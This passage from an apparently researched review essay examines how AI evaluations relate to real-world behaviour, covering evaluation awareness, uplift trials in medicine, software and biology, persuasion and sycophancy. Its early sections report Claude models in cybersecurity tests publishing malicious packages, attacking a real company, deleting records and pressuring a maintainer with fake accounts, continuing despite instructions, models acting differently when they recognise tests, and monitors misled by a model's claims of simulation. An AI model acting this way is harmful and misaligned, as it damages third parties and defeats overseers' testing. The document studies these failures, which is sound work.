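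Many of the failures involved a wrong guess about the test's purpose. Models that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen did not assign these guesses at random, and the cases that looked most like attacks may also have been the hardest. They also caution that the test and real cases match only approximately.

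### When tests reached real systems

In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, models treated real systems as part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of the four tests in which a configuration mistake had left Claude models connected to the internet.

| Model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
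| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Entered other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems |

Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for threats. The package repository removed the malicious package within an hour.

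Anthropic first explained the incidents by saying that the models believed they were in a simulation, but later decided that this explanation relied too heavily on what the models had written. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model had clearly judged only about 1% of them that way.

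Anthropic then replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. When the evidence that the internet was real was stronger, the share of replays in which the model's output stated this rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned its original route only when the replay included an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

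A separate incident occurred in July 2026 while AISI was testing Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

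Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case for AISI without internet access. They edited the summary from which the model continued its work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every replay. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 replays.

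It is therefore hard to argue that the model would have behaved well if it had known the target was real. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the case, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

Anthropic's unambiguous statement stopped the model's original plan in the package incident, while AISI's 16 edits did not stop the attack on the software project. Where the information appeared may explain part of the difference. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. AISI made its edits in a summary at the start of a replay that could last 50 steps. Because the replays were simulated, they can't fully show what the model would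 do when it could cause real harm.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested the models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within the permitted scope. Järviniemi and colleagues list similar incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google.

### Whether newer Claude models behave better

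To find out how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a third party outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none.

This looks like a large improvement, but the newer Claude models also raised the possibility more often that the exercise was a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. AISI therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of the test.

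GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. The model tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it stated that the results from its tools were made up. It might act more carefully on a real network, although the instructions did not permit these attacks in a simulation either. OpenAI found that its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

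*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic investigated its recent models and found Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, but said that the model's frequent suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

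Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during its automated audits. According to cheema, awareness of a test appeared to influence a specific choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. This is a fair criticism. A model that recognises a test might become more careful, or it might ignore a warning because it thinks nothing is at stake, and both would count towards the 43%. Anthropic could estimate the effect by suppressing the activity linked to awareness, running the same scenarios again and comparing the rates of misbehaviour.

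### Building tests from real conversations

Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by building it from real use. In 2025, Williams, Raymond and Carroll at OpenAI proposed a method that takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the model under test write a new one, so the user's request and the earlier messages are genuine.

The replies that remain may still sound like a different model. To test whether replacing more of the conversation solves this, Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the final messages. The original model's identity still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed, and replacing more messages did not steadily reduce this share. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models when possible.

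Tests of agents are harder to build this way, because the new model may take an action that nobody took in the original session. Testers then have to simulate the result. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated results can reveal that the session is a test.

AISI has shown that realistic tests of agents are possible. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a setup whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. This is the most encouraging evidence for realistic tests, but the realism has to be checked again for each new model, since OpenAI found that a test environment that convinces one generation of models may look artificial to the next. AISI later found that Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they behaved differently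 because they recognised the test.

Real conversations also contain few opportunities for serious misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in 0.01% of conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no failures. Developers therefore still need scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. Outside testers rarely have access to a company's private conversations, and public collections may not represent those conversations well.

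### Comparing predictions with use after release

A developer can check a test directly by writing down the rate of misbehaviour it predicts and comparing that with the rate in monitored use. The comparison is most informative when the developer predicts a separate rate for each kind of situation.

Suppose tests find that a model misbehaves in 10% of situations with a strong temptation and 0.1% of ordinary ones. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a strong temptation, the predicted overall rate is

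0.001 × 10% + 0.999 × 0.1% ≈ 0.11%

Suppose monitoring after release finds that the model misbehaves in 0.4% of conversations. If it misbehaves in 10% of tempting situations and 0.1% of ordinary ones, as predicted, then tempting situations must make up about 3% of conversations, more than the developer assumed. If tempting situations are as rare as expected, the model must behave differently in use than in tests, either because it recognised the tests or because the test scenarios left out something important.

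The study by Hsu and Arnesen comes close to this kind of check, although it compared a test with existing records of use instead of making predictions. The gap between performance in the test and in use varied by 27 points across the six models, so OpenAI could not correct future test scores by simply adding a fixed amount. A model that scored 20 points lower than another in the test could still do better in use.

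Developers also need to find the misbehaviour that occurs. Anthropic's first search for the cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four. A broader search covered about 481 million transcripts from tests and training, of which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found all four incidents and no others as severe. When Anthropic tried some newer automated monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, they wrongly judged that the model had done no real harm, because it had repeatedly claimed that its surroundings were simulated.

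Waiting until after release to check a prediction exposes users to any harm that the tests missed. Developers can get some of the same evidence earlier by monitoring how their own staff use a model, as OpenAI already does. But staff mostly use a model for their own kinds of work, so its behaviour with them may be a poor guide to how it behaves in situations that only outside users create.

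## Measuring what people achieve with a model

A model may behave in use exactly as it did in tests and still not help the people using it. A test usually gives the model a complete, well-written question and scores the answer directly, but a person has to decide what to tell the model, make sense of the reply and choose whether to act on it.

Suppose a model gives the right medical advice 95% of the time when it has the important facts, and never when it lacks them. If 70% of users mention those facts, and 75% of the users who get the right advice follow it, the advice leads to a good decision only about half the time (0.70 × 0.95 × 0.75 ≈ 0.50). Some of the other users would have decided well without any advice, so researchers also need to know how often people decide well on their own.

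*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), by Mina Lee and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure what people achieve with a model. The researchers had people use four models for social conversation, question answering, crossword puzzles, summarising and inventing metaphors. They studied the whole exchange as well as the final result, and asked users about their experience. People did not always get the best results with the models that performed best on their own.

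### How a randomised trial works

Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do a task with a model than without it. A randomised trial is the most reliable way to measure it.

The researchers first recruit people like those they want to draw a conclusion about. A model might help a beginner with a task but slow down an expert, so a trial with students provides little evidence about specialists.

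Researchers then decide what the control group may use. Most people without a language model still have a search engine, so a trial that forbade search would overstate how much the model adds to the help people can already get. The researchers then randomly choose which participants get the model, so that skill and motivation differ between the groups only by chance.

The researchers should also preregister the main outcome, such as the share of participants who complete the task, so that they can't choose a flattering one afterwards. Ideally, the people who grade the work don't know which participants had access to the model.

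Suppose 50 people work without the model and 10 succeed (20%), while 17 of the 50 people with the model succeed (34%). The uplift is 14 percentage points, and its standard error is

√( p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the two groups and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes. This gives √(0.16/50 + 0.2244/50), or about 8.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +31 points. The model may therefore have done nothing, or it may have more than doubled the success rate. A newspaper could report this result as "no significant effect" or as "70% more successes", and both would be accurate.

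The trial was too small to determine whether the groups' true rates differ. If those rates are 20% and 34%, researchers with 50 people per group would find a significant difference only about 36% of the time. They would need about 154 people per group to find one 80% of the time.

Some people who are offered the model won't use it. Researchers normally still count them in the group they were randomly assigned to, because people who choose to use a model may be more capable or more motivated than those who don't. The result therefore measures the effect of offering the model. If the model raises success by 20 percentage points among users but only 70% of the group use it, the measured uplift will be about 14 points.

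### Members of the public with medical questions

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people do with a model's medical advice. They gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home.

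When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well on the level of care, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of a little under half.

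The transcripts showed that information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the person's first message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but many users did not include it in their final answer. The models date from 2024, and people with real chest pain might describe it more carefully than people imagining it. But the gap between the models' own 94.9% and the users' 34.5% is so large that the models' scores would have been a very poor guide to how much they helped.

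*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines only how people respond to advice. The researchers showed 600 people in Germany a patient's description of real symptoms and asked how urgently the patient needed care. Participants then saw a reply from ChatGPT or from Ada, a symptom-checking app, and answered again. The researchers had obtained the replies beforehand by entering the whole description themselves, so participants could not leave out any facts.

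| Share of correct answers | Before ChatGPT's advice | After | Before Ada's advice | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 54.8% | 54.2% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Cases suitable for self-care | 16.3% | 8.1% | 13.1% | 36.9% |

After reading the advice, 83% of people given ChatGPT's and 73% of those given Ada's kept their first answer. Those who changed their answer after ChatGPT's advice mostly chose more urgent care, which made them worse at recognising problems they could treat at home. In separate interviews, one person complained that ChatGPT's answer was generic, and others said a list of very different possible causes made them want to see a doctor quickly. The trial had no group that answered twice without advice, but it assigned people to the two tools at random. The results suggest the form of the advice matters, as well as whether people describe their symptoms fully.

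A test of the model alone can also make it look worse than it would be in a conversation. Another team had reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, but their test required a single letter as the answer and didn't let the model ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on an asthma emergency in two formats. The model recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely.

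However, letting models answer in free text did not always help. On the four emergencies from the original study, six models underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers in the original format and in 50% of free-text answers. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was supposed to check or report. A test that ends after one reply can't show whether the patient would have done so, or what the model would have advised next.

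### Doctors and diagnostic systems

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses a case by asking questions and ordering tests. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist doctors who could consult reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 emergency department cases, the system scored 80.3% and the doctors scored 46.8%. The tests the system ordered would have cost between a third and a half as much as those the doctors ordered.

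The study used existing records instead of patients. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) explains that another AI agent answered the system's questions by retrieving details from these records. This meant that no patient could forget a symptom or misunderstand a question. The study also compared the system with doctors working without it. The results are strong evidence of the system's diagnostic ability, but they don't measure uplift.

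Trials that give doctors a model have had more modest results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a later trial on treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025, updated 2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-5.4. Its 100 cases were based on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and specialists rated how much each possible action would help or harm the patient. Then 101 generalist doctors each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Because every doctor worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between doctors affected the results less than in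 a trial with separate groups.

Doctors scored higher when they could use AI, but still lower than many AI systems alone. They didn't use the model much, averaging 1.8 exchanges in cases where they consulted it, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had included every recommendation the model gave them, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

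The doctors may not have rejected all the actions they left out. The scoring software often counted an action as missing if a doctor implied it without writing it down, and the doctors may not have thought a reply about a difficult case needed to cover routine counselling and follow-up. The scores are also based on written plans, so they can't show whether any patient would have been healthier.

Whether a person and a model working together count as a success depends on what they are compared with. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) summarises an analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In one experiment, people alone were right 55% of the time, people with AI 69% and the AI alone 73%. Working with the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but they would have been right more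 often if they had always accepted its answer. A hospital needs to compare doctors using a tool with doctors working alone when deciding whether to offer it, and with the tool alone when deciding whether a doctor should be able to overrule it.

Researchers have also begun to test these systems with real patients. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a study in which AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, interviewed 98 people before their appointments at a Boston hospital. Supervising clinicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though they clarified medical points in five. Having no stops in 98 conversations is still consistent with a true rate of such stops of about 3%. The study tested safety and acceptability, and its results don't show whether patients received better care than they would have without the chatbot.

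### Experienced software developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR with 16 developers working on established open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. The developers proposed 246 tasks, which were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Each developer worked both with and without AI, which made a trial with so few people feasible.

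The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers were wrong even about the direction of the effect, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. The slowdown is weaker evidence about programmers in general, because few people know their code as well as these developers did.

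METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which started in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original group, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

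The change from slower to faster is what one would expect from better tools, but both of the later intervals include zero. METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

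For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The average saving is 27.5%, but if the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the researchers will measure 5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate how much AI speeds developers up. The time records had also become less accurate, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

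Time per task doesn't capture the effects on colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records that the software company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual output rose, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster. The records come from ordinary work, without random assignment, so something else may have contributed to the change. They still suggest that a trial should track the code after the developer finishes writing it.

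### Novices and dangerous biology

Safety teams run uplift trials to find out whether a model would help someone without training do dangerous biological work. The results can help them judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold.

The research organisation RAND ran an early trial of this kind, in which teams tried to plan a biological attack. CSET notes that participants could spend up to 3,600 hours in total, and that the models of the time were not significantly more useful than the internet. The trial tested only planning, and someone with a good plan might still be unable to carry it out.

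*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), one of two trials published in February 2026, compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of questions and computer-based tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had results from experts using the internet for four of the sets, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so more skilled users could probably have got more out of them.

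The other trial took place in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use language models or a group that could use only the internet. The novices attempted five tasks over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
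| Completed the single task with the largest gain | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row, the main outcome, shows no sign of uplift, but its percentages correspond to only four people in one group and five in the other. When nearly everyone fails, a trial of this size can detect only a very large effect. The second row shows a difference of 13.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +29, which is almost the same as in the example with 50 people per group. People with models did better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

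The most natural explanation for the two trials' different results is that laboratory work depends on manual skill and practice, which a written answer can't supply. But the trials also differed in their participants, models and tasks. The laboratory result makes a very large uplift from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

### When the model is out of date before the trial ends

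The main objection to trials is that they are too slow. AMIE's conversations with patients ended in November 2025, and the study came out in October 2026. By the time the laboratory trial was published, its models were more than six months old, and developers had released stronger ones. A government deciding whether a new model is safe to release can't wait a year for trial results on the previous one.

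Some trial findings hold up better than others as models change. Doctors did not benefit fully from GPT-4, and doctors with GPT-5.4 still left out much of its good advice, so this pattern has lasted through several generations of models. The size of the uplift is less stable. Among METR's original developers, the estimated effect moved by 37 points between two trials that began about six months apart, although changes to the participants and tasks in the second trial make the true shift uncertain.

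Replacing the participants with simulated users would be much faster, because a computer can run thousands of conversations in a day. One language model receives the patient's description and plays the patient, the model under test gives advice, and the simulated patient then chooses what to do.

Bean, Payne and colleagues compared simulated patients with the people in their own trial. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for people using the same models. The simulation also failed to predict which difficulties people would have, probably because a language model playing a patient tends to pass on every fact it was given and read the whole reply, so it rarely makes the mistakes people made in the trial.

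Even writing a realistic message from a patient is difficult for a model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a model to rewrite 60 medical cases in a patient's words without changing the facts, and a doctor judged that eight of the rewrites had changed the urgency or the content. The simulated users in Anthropic's Petri were also unrealistic, because they asked far more questions than real users did.

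Simulations may still be useful for deciding which trials to run. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes interest in using a language model's predictions as a pilot study, so that researchers can spend their money on the experiments most likely to show an effect. A simulation that always overestimates results by 25 points could still identify the better of two designs. But another simulation could predict no difference where people would show a large one, and researchers who dropped that experiment would never discover the mistake. They should therefore also run some of the trials that look unpromising in simulation.

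Researchers can also make trials with people faster. Kopka and colleagues recruited their 600 participants in three days, and each participant took about four minutes, but the paper appeared ten months later. For such short tasks, a team could save more time by preparing the analysis in advance and publishing the results immediately than by replacing the participants.

Longer tasks require other changes to the trial design. METR is considering running shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay and giving all developers the same tasks instead of letting them choose. Assigned tasks would prevent developers from holding back the work where AI helps most, but developers would lose the familiarity with a project that made the first trial realistic. METR could instead assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop developers from choosing tasks to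 suit the trial, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and METR would need more developers to detect the same effect.

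## Measuring how a model affects its users

Uplift trials score the work that people produce with a model. These scores don't measure whether using the model also changed people's political opinions, made them more confident in a bad decision, or got them into the habit of asking the chatbot before they ask a friend. Researchers measure such effects mainly with questionnaires, in which people rate their agreement, loneliness or trust on a numerical scale, and sometimes by observing what people do, such as whether they donate money.

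People's questionnaire answers can change even when nothing has happened to them, so a before-and-after comparison needs a control group. If support for a policy rises from 45 to 56 points out of 100 among people who talk to a persuasive model, and from 45 to 47 among people who don't, the model's effect is 9 points rather than 11.

### How far a model can move political opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a model instructed to argue for it. They could stop after two exchanges and still get paid, but conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

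Compared with a control group, GPT-4o (March 2025) moved opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1. These are averages, so a 10-point effect could mean everyone moved 10 points or one person in five moved 50. When the researchers contacted people again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Giving a model personal information so it could tailor its arguments to each person, which many people worry about, added only about 0.4 points to its persuasive effect, while ten times more training compute added about 1.6. Instructions mattered more, as models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict which of several candidate replies would be most persuasive. Using it raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter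 Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model.

Greater persuasiveness tended to come with lower accuracy. Telling GPT-4o to use facts reduced the share of its claims that checkers rated accurate from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points while making 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation. Accuracy probably fell because a model that produces as many facts as it can gets more of them wrong. The inaccurate claims probably weren't what persuaded people, since one model that was told to make up information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

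Later experiments support the idea that the volume of information matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could earn up to £1,000 in prizes. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. But the models wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against the AI disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6).

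People can move a slider on a survey without committing to anything, so the team also tested whether the AI could persuade people to donate to the charity Save the Children. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money. Neither set of experiments shows how often people outside a paid study would spend ten minutes debating policy with a chatbot.

### Scoring sycophancy from text

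Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when this isn't warranted. The simplest test is to state something false, such as that Nice is the capital of France, and see whether the model agrees. Sycophancy in personal advice is harder to score because there is often no correct answer.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used human opinion as the standard instead. They collected 11,587 requests for advice, accounts of conflicts and descriptions of harmful actions, and had a language model judge the replies of 11 models. Their measure was

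action endorsement rate = replies endorsing the user's action / replies clearly endorsing or rejecting it

On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and included only cases where the community had decided they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

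The formula leaves out the many replies that take no clear position. For the 3,027 general requests for advice, a typical model's rate is based on only 885 replies. If a model endorses 20 actions out of 100, rejects 10 and stays neutral on 70, its rate is 67%, even though it endorses only 20% of the actions. The rate is useful for comparing models, but it overstates how often a user will hear "you did the right thing".

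Evaluators can also ask people to rate a chatbot. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) is a questionnaire that covers uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement. People who used it rated deliberately sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than restrained ones (Cohen's d). Psychologists usually regard a difference of 0.8 as large. People can therefore recognise blatant sycophancy, but these ratings don't measure whether it changes what they do.

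### What sycophancy does to people

Cheng and colleagues tested this in three experiments. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read either a reply that supported them or one that agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. The table shows how sycophancy changed participants' answers on seven-point scales.

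| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varying its stated source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but still clear after a single conversation. Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again.

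All the participants received advice, however, so the experiments can't show whether people would have been better off without it. Part of the difference may also be because the other reply told people they were wrong, which may have made them more willing to apologise. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that didn't talk to a model. The study gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a pool of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a model or didn't, and then decided.

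The model was sycophantic by the text measures, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. But the choices of people with opposite leanings moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% predicted that the model would push people further in the direction they already favoured. People who talked to the model were also slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The likely reason is that even a one-sided reply contained some facts or counterarguments that people hadn't considered.

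These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the model more sycophantic, it moved people less from their initial leanings, as expected, but the benefit of getting information outweighed this effect. That may not be true for every task. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had to discover a hidden rule, and a popular chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to it. Finding a rule depends on looking for examples that would prove a guess wrong, which an agreeable assistant may not encourage.

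Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a model discussed personal problems with it 12 times in three weeks. At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. With a difference of this size (d = 0.20), a random member of the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random member of the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The sycophantic group also had a weaker preference for getting advice from friends and family rather than AI. But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did and showed no loss of intellectual humility.

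The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary use. The effects could also grow over a longer period, which a three-week trial can't show.

Evidence on whether people prefer sycophantic models is mixed. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three versions chose the sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary model was already fairly sycophantic, so people may like a moderate amount of agreement but dislike more than that.

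### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28, four days after the release began. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*).

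One probable cause was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so training on their votes can favour agreement over accuracy or good advice. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

The update then passed the company's usual checks. Its scores on standard tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to rely on the test results. The A/B test measured users' approval, which was part of what had caused the problem, so the test could not have caught it.

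OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related behaviour. The company could have tested for it without a long trial by giving the old and new versions the same few thousand personal questions and comparing their endorsement rates. This would probably have shown that the model had changed, though it would not have measured the harm to users. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release even when A/B results look good.

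### Loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

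None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on them, and people who trusted it more or felt more attracted to it were more dependent on it. The last two findings are only correlations. Heavy use may make people lonely, but lonely people may use a chatbot more, or something else, such as a divorce, may cause both. The trial randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation, but not the amount of use. To measure the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to use the chatbot more than others.

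Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomised the strength of a model's relationship-seeking behaviour, such as expressing emotion and showing personal interest in the user. They found a direction in the activations of a Llama model that corresponded to this behaviour, and added or subtracted different amounts of it to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. In the UK, 2,028 people each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

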